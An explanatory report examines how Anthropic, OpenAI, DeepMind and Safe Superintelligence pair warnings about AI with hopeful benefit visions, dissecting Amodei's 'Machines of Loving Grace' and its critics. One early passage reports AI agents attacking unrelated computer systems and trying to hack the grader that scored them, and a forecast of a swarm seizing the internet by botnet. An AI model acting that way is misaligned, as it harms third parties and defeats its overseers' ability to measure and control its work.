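# How Safety-Focused AI Labs Use Visions of AI's Benefits to Justify Building It

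## Which labs warn about AI while promising great benefits from it?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given time. A few companies build it, and some of their founders have said for years that it could lead to human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm of similar scale. The same founders also publish hopeful accounts of AI curing diseases and ending poverty.

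Anthropic, whose Claude models are among the most capable in the world, is the clearest example. When it sold shares to the public in November 2026, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Two months earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opened *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay about slowing AI down, by writing that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

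A developer can consistently believe that AI could do both great good and great harm, but its decision to build AI needs explaining. Here, a safety-focused lab is a frontier AI developer that gives reducing AI's dangers as a reason for its existence. A benefit vision is a developer's public account of the large goods that advanced AI could bring. This report examines how benefit visions enter safety-focused labs' reasoning for building AI.

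### The dangers the labs name

Amodei's September essay lists the risks of losing control over AI systems, misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Semafor reported that he had also warned in an earlier essay that autocratic states could use AI for repression. Some of these harms would fall short of catastrophe. Mass unemployment, for example, would be grave, but a society can recover from it. But in May 2023, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who later founded Safe Superintelligence, all signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

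Loss of control is the hardest of these dangers to picture, and Amodei illustrates it with a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that also disregarded its instructions could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their operators never approved, but the botnet scenario is a forecast by someone who is promoting a policy.

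Rapid progress makes all of this harder to manage, and the labs expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Once a model can do part of a researcher's job, its successor arrives sooner and can do a larger part. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was already doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, including its own AI. By September, Amodei thought that this loop was starting to close across the industry and that, unchecked, it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

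A pause, usually proposed as an international agreement, would temporarily halt the development of more capable frontier AI. Pacing would instead slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Labs would keep training stronger models, but take the time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

Amodei wants to pace AI development rather than pause it. He thinks a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, would have wasted the extra time because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". A lab that favours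 pacing can keep building AI while warning about it, whereas a lab that favoured a pause would have to explain why it had not stopped, or say what it was waiting for others to do.

### Four labs and the people who doubt them

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis recalled their pitch to investors as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else," in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced and published. By step two he chiefly meant science and medicine, where his best-known result is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins. He also warns of a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and asks for regulation quick enough to keep up with them. But he describes DeepMind's purpose as building the ultimate tool for science, so the lab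 is safety-focused only in a loose sense. OpenAI's founders had early doubts about DeepMind because they did not want Google alone to control the technology.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, benefits all of humanity. Safety was part of the mission from the start, and the nonprofit form was supposed to protect it. OpenAI has since become a very large business, but Taylor (2025), the board's chair, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit still controls it and holds a stake worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the nonprofit pledged to give away $1 billion over the following year. The most consequential doubters were OpenAI's own staff. Several former employees told Nolan that the group who left to start Anthropic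 felt OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and didn't deserve to be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Amodei did not get on.

Seven of those who left founded Anthropic in 2021, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela. It had a safety team before it had a product, and it fits the definition of a safety-focused lab most closely because Amodei says its purpose is to reduce risk. He argues that a company that built carefully could make the whole industry's models less dangerous than they would be if it did not exist. Its critics now include former allies. Steven Adler, once a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, joined more than a hundred protesters outside its headquarters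 on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Adler's remark reports the opinion of unnamed colleagues, so it is better evidence of lost trust than of danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different objection that would hold even if Anthropic's safety work were excellent. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it deplores, and argues that an industry in that position should not police itself.

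Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. The founders announced a single goal, product and road map. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), they would sell nothing before reaching that goal and would not compete with rivals on leaderboards, an approach they called scaling "in peace".

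Unlike the other three labs, SSI has published almost no vision of AI's benefits. For two years its website held little beyond a short mission statement and a recruitment page. It had still raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes, in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A lab can evidently raise capital without publishing a hopeful essay, at least if it is led by a scientist of Sutskever's standing. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 SSI had no product or revenue but was valued at $32 billion. It also reported SSI's statement that an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia would let it multiply its computing power tenfold in a year. Taking this much money from investors may make it hard for SSI to stay insulated from commercial pressure.

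### The main texts, 2010 to November 2026

- 2010: DeepMind's pitch to investors promises to solve intelligence and then everything else.
- 2018: OpenAI's charter commits the company to AGI that benefits everyone, a theme that heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts with the more political principles Altman published in 2026.
- June 2024: Safe Superintelligence's founders announce their one goal and one product.
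- October 2024: Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, sketches a world in which powerful AI goes right, and denies being a "doomer", a usually hostile label for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.
- October 2025: Taylor presents OpenAI's new corporate structure as a means to its mission.
- January 2026: Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", which Axios calls a sequel to the 2024 essay, turns to the dangers.
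- June 2026: Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publish the company's plan, "Built to benefit everyone".
- September 2026: Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" calls for slower progress in capabilities.
- November 2026: Amodei's "Part 2" proposes principles for legislation and restates why Anthropic builds.
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for smarter AI and for limits on superintelligence.

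"Powerful AI" in the 2024 entry is Amodei's term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run in millions of copies. He dislikes the term "AGI", which OpenAI and DeepMind prefer.

OpenAI's plan of June 2026 is the fullest recent vision of AI's benefits from a lab other than Anthropic. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) sets out three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". The plan has also appeared as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", the title given in NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*.

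The first goal is in tension with Amodei's fear of recursive self-improvement. Altman and Pachocki expect that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. They defend this partly on safety grounds. Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is a hard research problem, and they believe their researchers will need AI's help to solve it. OpenAI therefore sees the process that Amodei says labs should pursue "very carefully, if at all" as part of how to make AI safe. Both could be right, because AI that speeds up alignment research will also speed up capabilities research. The outcome depends on which gains more, and the plan doesn't include an estimate of that.

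Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. But they dwell most on the danger of concentrated power, and their answer is that AI should be cheap and available to everyone. Access alone does not determine who holds power, because one company can still decide how a model used by a billion people is trained, limited and priced.

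They argue for optimism by comparing AI to electricity, which reached rural America in the 1920s and brought first light and refrigeration, then possibilities that nobody had planned. On safety, they compare it to the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests. The car comparison works for harms that come a little at a time, since societies learned to make cars safer over decades of accidents. They would not have decades to learn from a catastrophe of the kind these labs describe.

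### Three claims that need separate arguments

Benefit visions tend to run together three claims:

1. AI will bring great benefits.
2. The world should build it now.
3. This lab should build it.

The first claim is a prediction about a technology. Its truth doesn't depend on who builds AI or whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2048.

The second is a judgement about timing. To support it, a lab has to compare what people lose by waiting with how much safety they would gain. Amodei writes in the September essay that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure a few years later. The story shows that people can die because of a delay, but the comparison also requires an estimate of how much risk a faster schedule adds, which the story doesn't provide.

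The third claim is about one company and depends on what would happen if that company stayed out. Someone who wants the cures, but later, accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Someone else may accept both and still think that Anthropic, or OpenAI, is the wrong builder. A lab can also accept the third claim while doubting the second, if it thinks the world is moving too fast but concludes that its rivals will not stop and that it had better be among the leaders. Amodei's position in late 2026 comes close to this, though he rejects a pause outright.

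Amodei's reasons for rejecting it show how easily the claims merge. In one sentence of "Part 2" he gives three: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The benefits support the first claim. The possibility of safety bears on the second, if labs can achieve it at their current speed. The point about authoritarian states is a reason for some democratic country to build AI, but not for Anthropic in particular to do so. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He finds the openings of Amodei's essays frustrating because Amodei asserts that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

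In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI also move straight from AI's benefits to the need to build more of it. They list what AI already does for science, business, medicine and national security, and in the next sentence call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They then say that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. This argument supports having several builders, and any of OpenAI's rivals could use it equally well.

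## What does "Machines of Loving Grace" promise, and on what reasoning?

"Machines of Loving Grace" is the most detailed defence of the claim that AI will bring great benefits. Amodei describes what could happen in five areas of human life in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right. He calls these outcomes guesses, but he explains his reasoning, so readers can check it.

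Amodei's timelines start when powerful AI exists, so its definition matters. Such a model could outthink Nobel laureates, work alone for weeks, prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It could do anything a person can do remotely, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

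In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei argues that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not transform the world within days, because it takes time to build hardware and run experiments. He also rejects the view that it would add very little because data and social habits already hold progress back. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

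### Returns to intelligence

An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence in the same way and ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that limit the answer:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
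- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even a vastly better computer can predict only a little further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back technologies that work, as he thinks they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
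- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Most of these limits loosen with time. A clever biologist might replace a slow animal experiment with a quick test on cells, for example. Amodei therefore expects powerful AI to run into bottlenecks at first and then find ways around many of them. Making a forecast with this framework still requires judging how much each limit constrains progress in each field. Amodei does this most carefully for biology, where he has worked as a researcher.

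### How a century of biology could fit into a decade

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

He then argues that such discoveries depend mainly on talent. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Successful projects also often began as cheap afterthoughts, so lack of money can't have been the main constraint.

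Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so teams of powerful AIs could pursue them at the same time. Amodei stresses that he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, carries them out through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, not software for analysing biologists' data. He guesses that this would increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold. At ten times the normal rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

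Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, even though the average rate is the same. He reasons that experiments and new equipment impose a fixed delay. Running more projects side by side doesn't remove it, because each project still needs several rounds of trial and error, and a single year is too short for them.

The step about talent is the weakest, because Amodei draws his evidence from successes. A scientist who makes one great discovery attracts money, equipment and good students, which make a second discovery more likely whatever role skill played in the first. His examples don't include cheap projects that failed. The tenfold figure is his own judgement, and he offers no measurement to support it.

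The compressed century lets Amodei replace a question about AI with an easier one about what human scientists would achieve by about 2100 anyway. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and he thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible. The trend alone wouldn't produce that, since a 2% annual fall compounds to 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so he considers another doubling, to 150, to be "on trend". He relies on this trend even though he acknowledges that the earlier rise came mostly from preventing early deaths from disease, while the next would require slowing ageing.

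### Five predictions, in falling order of confidence

Amodei attaches no probabilities to his predictions, but his wording becomes more doubtful as he moves from laboratories to societies.

| Area | Main prediction | Date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, an end to most cancer, and a doubled lifespan | 5–10 years after powerful AI | His "basic prediction", though he expects to be wrong on details |
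| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness, and better mood and focus for everyone | 5–10 years after powerful AI | A guess that rests on the biology argument; less sure about conditions rooted in the brain's structure |
| Poverty | Poor countries healthier than rich ones are today, and perhaps 20% annual growth | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Optimistic about health; "hopeful, though not confident" about growth |
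| Peace and governance | Democracies lead the world, and AI makes courts and public services fairer | Same period, if democracies gain the lead | Much lower; some ideas may be "unrealistically utopian" |
| Work and meaning | People find meaning without paid work, and society reorganises the economy | No date for the change | No clear answers |

Amodei bases his mental health forecast on the same argument he makes for biology. He also expects research on artificial neural networks to help explain the brain, because both are networks of simple units that learn, and the artificial ones are much easier to experiment on.

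Poverty is harder because inventing a cure doesn't get it to the people who need it. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and Amodei writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI made rich countries richer but did little for poor ones. He is fairly hopeful about medicine because health campaigns eradicated smallpox and have nearly eradicated polio. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

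Amodei calls his 20% annual growth rate a "dream scenario". Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, and he thinks AI advice to governments could achieve that rate. The natural spread of new technology would supply the other 10%. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in five to ten years. It would take the full ten, because at 20% a year an income of $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, and population growth would slow the rise per person.

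The obstacles Amodei names are corruption, weak institutions, governments that may not want an AI's advice, and people who refuse treatment. He adds that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. This weakens his use of East Asia as a precedent, because he attributes the region's success partly to export-led industry.

Amodei sees "no strong reason" why AI would favour democracy and peace in the way he thinks it will favour health. If anything, he worries about the reverse, because AI can improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep rivals from catching up. They would use AI for military superiority and share its benefits with countries that join them. He thinks AI might also undermine dictators, for instance by getting information past their censors,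 but only if this strategy succeeds in keeping democracies in the lead.

Amodei expects comparative advantage, the principle that people can still earn a living at what they do relatively well, to keep people employed at first. If AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and expands to keep people working. He expects this to stop once AI can do everything well and cheaply enough, and suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the solution. He worries less about whether people will find meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from relationships. He enjoys swimming and video games and doesn't mind that someone else is much better at them.

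### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty accepts that AI will speed up biology but thinks other things have to improve first. McCarty points out that biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without testing it. They still don't know what hundreds of *E. coli*'s genes do, even though it is the microbe they have studied most. Testing is also slow, since copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To discover this, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish.

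McCarty concludes that scientists need faster experiments and better data before they can build the AI models that biology requires. Amodei lists the same obstacles, but expects the AI itself to invent the instruments and collect the data. Human biologists developed CRISPR editing with the data they had, so his answer is plausible if powerful AI matches the best scientists, though the AI would still have to wait for cells to grow in its experiments.

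Others doubt that better computation can solve the hardest problems. Dattani and Trefethen, in *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, discuss the biologist Claus Wilke's remark that "We still can't predict much of anything in biology." The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, in BioCentury's *How Derek Lowe made a blog about drug development popular* (2024), said that AI was least useful for the problems drug companies most want to solve, which are choosing the target a drug should act on and predicting whether the drug will be toxic in people. Lowe was speaking months before Amodei's essay, about much weaker AI than Amodei describes. A virtual biologist could run new experiments to find targets, but human trials are still the surest way to learn whether a drug harms people.

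Clinical trials are therefore the most serious bottleneck. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. He thinks about a year per drug would fit his forecast.

In a later interview he again suggested that trials of better drugs might take a year. Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it unusually well in rats, and 83.7% of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8%. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. A trial must wait until enough participants break bones, so it typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people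 for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

This is strong evidence against a general speed-up, because here better prediction did not make trials short or attract investment. A drug with a much larger effect would need fewer trial participants, as Amodei says. But the trial would still have to last long enough for people in the comparison group to have fractures and for slow side effects to appear. Ageing is the extreme case, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without knowing it yet.

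A reader at Asimov Press replied to Teslo that today's slow trials hardly matter if a century of science happens in a decade. That would be right if the new science included ways to test drugs without waiting for patients. One way is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome doctors care about, as bone density predicts fractures. But Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density, and she blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process more than the science.

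Amodei has since moved towards her position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the system. At that speed, only drugs that enter the process in the first two or three years after powerful AI arrives would reach patients within ten. Finding drugs faster wouldn't help much with this. In *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), Kazimi, who runs a drug company, puts discovery at only the first four years of a decade or more of work. The promise of cures in five to ten years now depends on legislators and regulators as well as on AI.

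### Economists expect less, and some AI forecasters expect more

In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Chad Jones notes that a desk computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. He explains this with "weak links". A failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger despite the quality of its other parts. The tasks that machines can't do similarly hold back an economy, even if machines do everything else brilliantly.

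Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model of this. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* says the model implies that output will be only 4% higher by 2040, and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) traces the result to two numbers in the model: machines take over about 2% of tasks from people each year, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, is 0.2.

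That is a very low elasticity. Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, and machines make half of them free and unlimited. If workers stay in their old jobs, output rises by only 19%. If all the displaced workers move to the other half of the tasks, output reaches about 2.4 times its old level, a large but one-time gain.

Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed list of tasks, with a long tail that machines are slow to take over. A sufficiently general AI could take over the weak links too, and then the elasticity would no longer matter. So the dispute is mainly about how general AI will be. Amodei's definition of powerful AI puts him closer to Bayesian Investor, but that AI has no body, and he expects people to keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time. By his own account, then, some weak links would remain after it arrives.

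Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that sectors whose productivity grows slowly tend to take up a larger share of the economy over time. Many of them are inefficient and run or subsidised by government, and he doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had named Cowen as a careful thinker who raised this sort of concern. He replied in part that medicine is an exception, because doctors and patients generally do use new drugs once they exist. This reply supports Amodei's health forecast better than his hopes for fairer courts and public services, which are the kind of institutions Cowen has in mind.

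Critics who expect AI to transform the world think Amodei is too cautious. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #86*, liked the essay but would be very surprised if the world stayed economically normal for five years after powerful AI arrived. He thinks biology could move faster than Amodei predicts, because more experiments could run in parallel and a rich society would be eager for results. He also reports that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra read the essay as a lower bound on what AI could do if the biggest risks were gone.

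Amodei answers that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will still apply. He also writes in a footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence. Mowshowitz finds this confusing because it is unclear whether Amodei is predicting that pace or hoping that nobody will exceed it.

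### The forecast in December 2026

Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. AI now meets parts of his definition, but not all of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A week earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

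These successes fit Amodei's framework well. Mathematicians don't have to recruit patients or wait for cells to grow, so extra intelligence should produce results in mathematics first. For the same reason, the successes provide little evidence of how fast biology can advance.

Amodei has continued to expect the "country of geniuses" soon, though he is uncertain of the date. Axios reported in January 2026 that he strongly believed it would come within a year or two. Amodei (2026) is more guarded in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that it could be that soon or "considerably further out".

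None of the health predictions in "Machines of Loving Grace" is due yet. In the October 2024 essay, Amodei imagined all the cures it lists arriving in seven to twelve years on an aggressive timeline, or between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which gives the same dates. But the essay counted those five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, while the later statement counts them from when he wrote it. If powerful AI takes until 2030, the essay's reasoning points to 2035 to 2040.

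Amodei's view of work has changed more. In 2024 he expected comparative advantage to keep almost everyone employed in the short term. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The people who lose those jobs could find other work, so the two forecasts don't strictly conflict. But in June he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, a much less reassuring short-term outlook than the essay's.

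### What the forecast takes for granted

Amodei sets aside whether and when anyone will build powerful AI and asks what happens afterwards, assuming that people have dealt with its dangers. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get faster results, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". In January 2026 he described the essay as the dream of a civilisation in which "the risks had been addressed".

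Mowshowitz compares this to assuming a can opener, after the joke about an economist stranded on an island with only tinned food. He accepts it as a way of exploring the benefits, but warns that readers can easily mistake the result for what will happen by default. He also thinks it undermines the discussion of democracy, because how people keep control of AI will partly determine who holds power afterwards, so Amodei can't treat the question of power separately while leaving the question of control unexplained. Mowshowitz adds that rival governments would react to the entente as soon as they learned of it, and Haydn Belfield, whom he also cites, asks what they would do if they faced permanent inferiority. Amodei's answer is that they would eventually do better by accepting a share of the benefits, but this doesn't address the dangerous period before they accept.

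The essay also has little on how changes in one area could cause problems in another. *Thoughts on Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a post on a personal blog, criticises Amodei for treating society as a set of loosely connected parts. Amodei does trace some helpful connections, such as better health strengthening democracy, but he doesn't discuss how a lifespan of 150 years would also let a dictator rule for much longer.

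Amodei forecasts how good the outcome could be if AI is both powerful and safe, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. He also doesn't argue that Anthropic should build the technology. He comes closest when he urges democracies to build AI quickly, but that is advice to countries. He even says that many of the benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything, and he doesn't say which cures would come later, or never, if Anthropic didn't exist.

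## Why would a company that warns about AI publish hopeful essays?

Amodei opens "Machines of Loving Grace" by saying that people sometimes take him for a pessimist or a "doomer" because Anthropic does so much research on AI's risks. He doesn't think he is one at all. He concentrates on the risks partly because he sees them as "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future.

On this account, the warnings and the hopes come from the same belief. Somebody who expects AI to cure cancer has more to lose from a catastrophe than somebody who expects a better search engine. Even so, Anthropic had existed for three years before Dario Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace," which begins by explaining why he and the company had said so little about AI's benefits.

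### Four reasons to talk mostly about risk

Amodei's first reason for focusing on risk is that he can do more good there. He thinks market forces will bring many of AI's benefits whatever anyone writes, whereas people can greatly change how likely the risks are. By that standard, his chapters on medicine are a poor use of his time, since companies will want to sell cures anyway. The chapters on poverty and democracy are easier to defend, because he doubts that markets alone will deliver those benefits and wants readers to work for them. His later worry that slow drug approval could delay cures also gives him a reason to write about medicine.

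He also doesn't want to sound like a propagandist. An AI company that praises AI can seem to be distracting people from the harms, and he thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for promoting what you already own. A long essay by an AI company's chief executive about how good AI could be fits that description. In his defence, he advertises no product, explains early on what limits AI, and expects to be wrong about many details.

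His rule is also about how much time he spends on benefits. When the essay appeared, some readers on AI safety forums complained that Anthropic had published nothing so readable about extinction, and one doubted that Amodei would soon follow it with an equally thorough account of the dangers. Fifteen months later, he published "The Adolescence of Technology", which Quartz put at 38 pages. His long essays since then have mostly been about dangers and policy, so the complaint was fair in 2024 but is much weaker now.

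Third, he wants to avoid grandiosity. He dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thinks it dangerous to treat companies as if they shape the world alone. He keeps to this in substance, asking specialists to write a better version of the essay and hoping only that "we" can play "some small role" in bringing the good future about. But his tone comes close to the religious language he objects to. He takes his title from a poem, predicts that many people will be "literally moved to tears", and calls the future he describes "a thing of transcendent beauty".

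Finally, Amodei avoids science fiction because it makes people take claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about which futures are desirable. He keeps to this for most of the essay, and sets aside copying minds into computers as unlikely within the five to ten years he considers. But he ends with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, admitting in a footnote that he is "breaking my own rule". The novel's hero comes from a cooperative society called the Culture and defeats the emperor of a brutal empire at the game that decides who rules there. Amodei takes the story to illustrate that values like the Culture's are a winning strategy.

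This lapse matters more than the tone because Banks chose who would win, so his novel can't be evidence that decent societies beat ruthless ones. A reader moved by the novel may accept an assumption that Amodei hasn't defended. That assumption also fits badly with his chapter on governance, where he writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely", though in the closing pages he describes democracy and the rule of law as roughly where humanity was already going.

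Amodei wrote the essay despite these reservations because he thinks fear doesn't motivate people enough on its own. He thinks they also need "something we're fighting for", an outcome that leaves everyone better off and is attractive enough that they put their quarrels aside. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that hope leads people to handle AI more carefully, and hope could also make them impatient for the benefits. Trying to inspire people also gives the essay two purposes that can conflict, because a forecaster should dwell on how things might go wrong, which someone rallying people has a reason to avoid.

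### "Doomer"

People still called Amodei a doomer after he denied being one. In mid-2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a doomer who keeps building AI must either be dishonest or believe that only he is fit to control it. Around the same time, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. According to Huang, Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

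Both men had commercial interests in the dispute. Meta was giving away its models, and Nvidia makes the chips that Amodei wants to keep out of China. But LeCun's dilemma deserves an answer whatever his interests, and a hopeful essay doesn't provide one. Amodei answers that others will build the technology anyway, a possibility LeCun leaves out.

In interviews that year, Amodei responded to the label by describing how his father died before there was a cure for his illness. In his September 2026 essay, he added that he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. These experiences make it hard to believe that he is indifferent to AI's benefits. They have no bearing on whether his company should build AI, since a person can badly want cures and still misjudge who should control the technology.

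By 2026, Amodei's critics were complaining more about his effect on the public. Fortune (2026) reported in June that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar" until March, blamed AI chief executives for hyping the risks without explaining the benefits. This is a strange complaint to make about Amodei, who had written one of the most detailed published accounts of the benefits. In August, the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei had helped to turn Americans against AI and that this was feeding opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Baker wanted him to present AI more positively.

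In "Policy on the AI Exponential", Amodei rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing", because he thinks people are worried about real risks. He told Baker that the industry faces "a crisis of trust" and that no "glitzy marketing campaign" would end it. Kahn reports that Amodei thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He wanted them to win trust by doing things like curing cancer.

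This is a change of emphasis from 2024, when he thought an inspiring description of the future could itself do some good. It also gives critics a standard to hold him to, because outsiders can check whether AI has cured a disease.

### "Regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture means that a firm shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. Sacks first made this accusation in response to another attempt to combine hope and fear, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", which Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, published in October 2025. Lee (2025) noted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Clark was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He argued that people must acknowledge what it is and master their fears before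 they can tame and live with it. Like Amodei, he presented facing the danger as the way to a good future.

Sacks, who was still at the White House, answered on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

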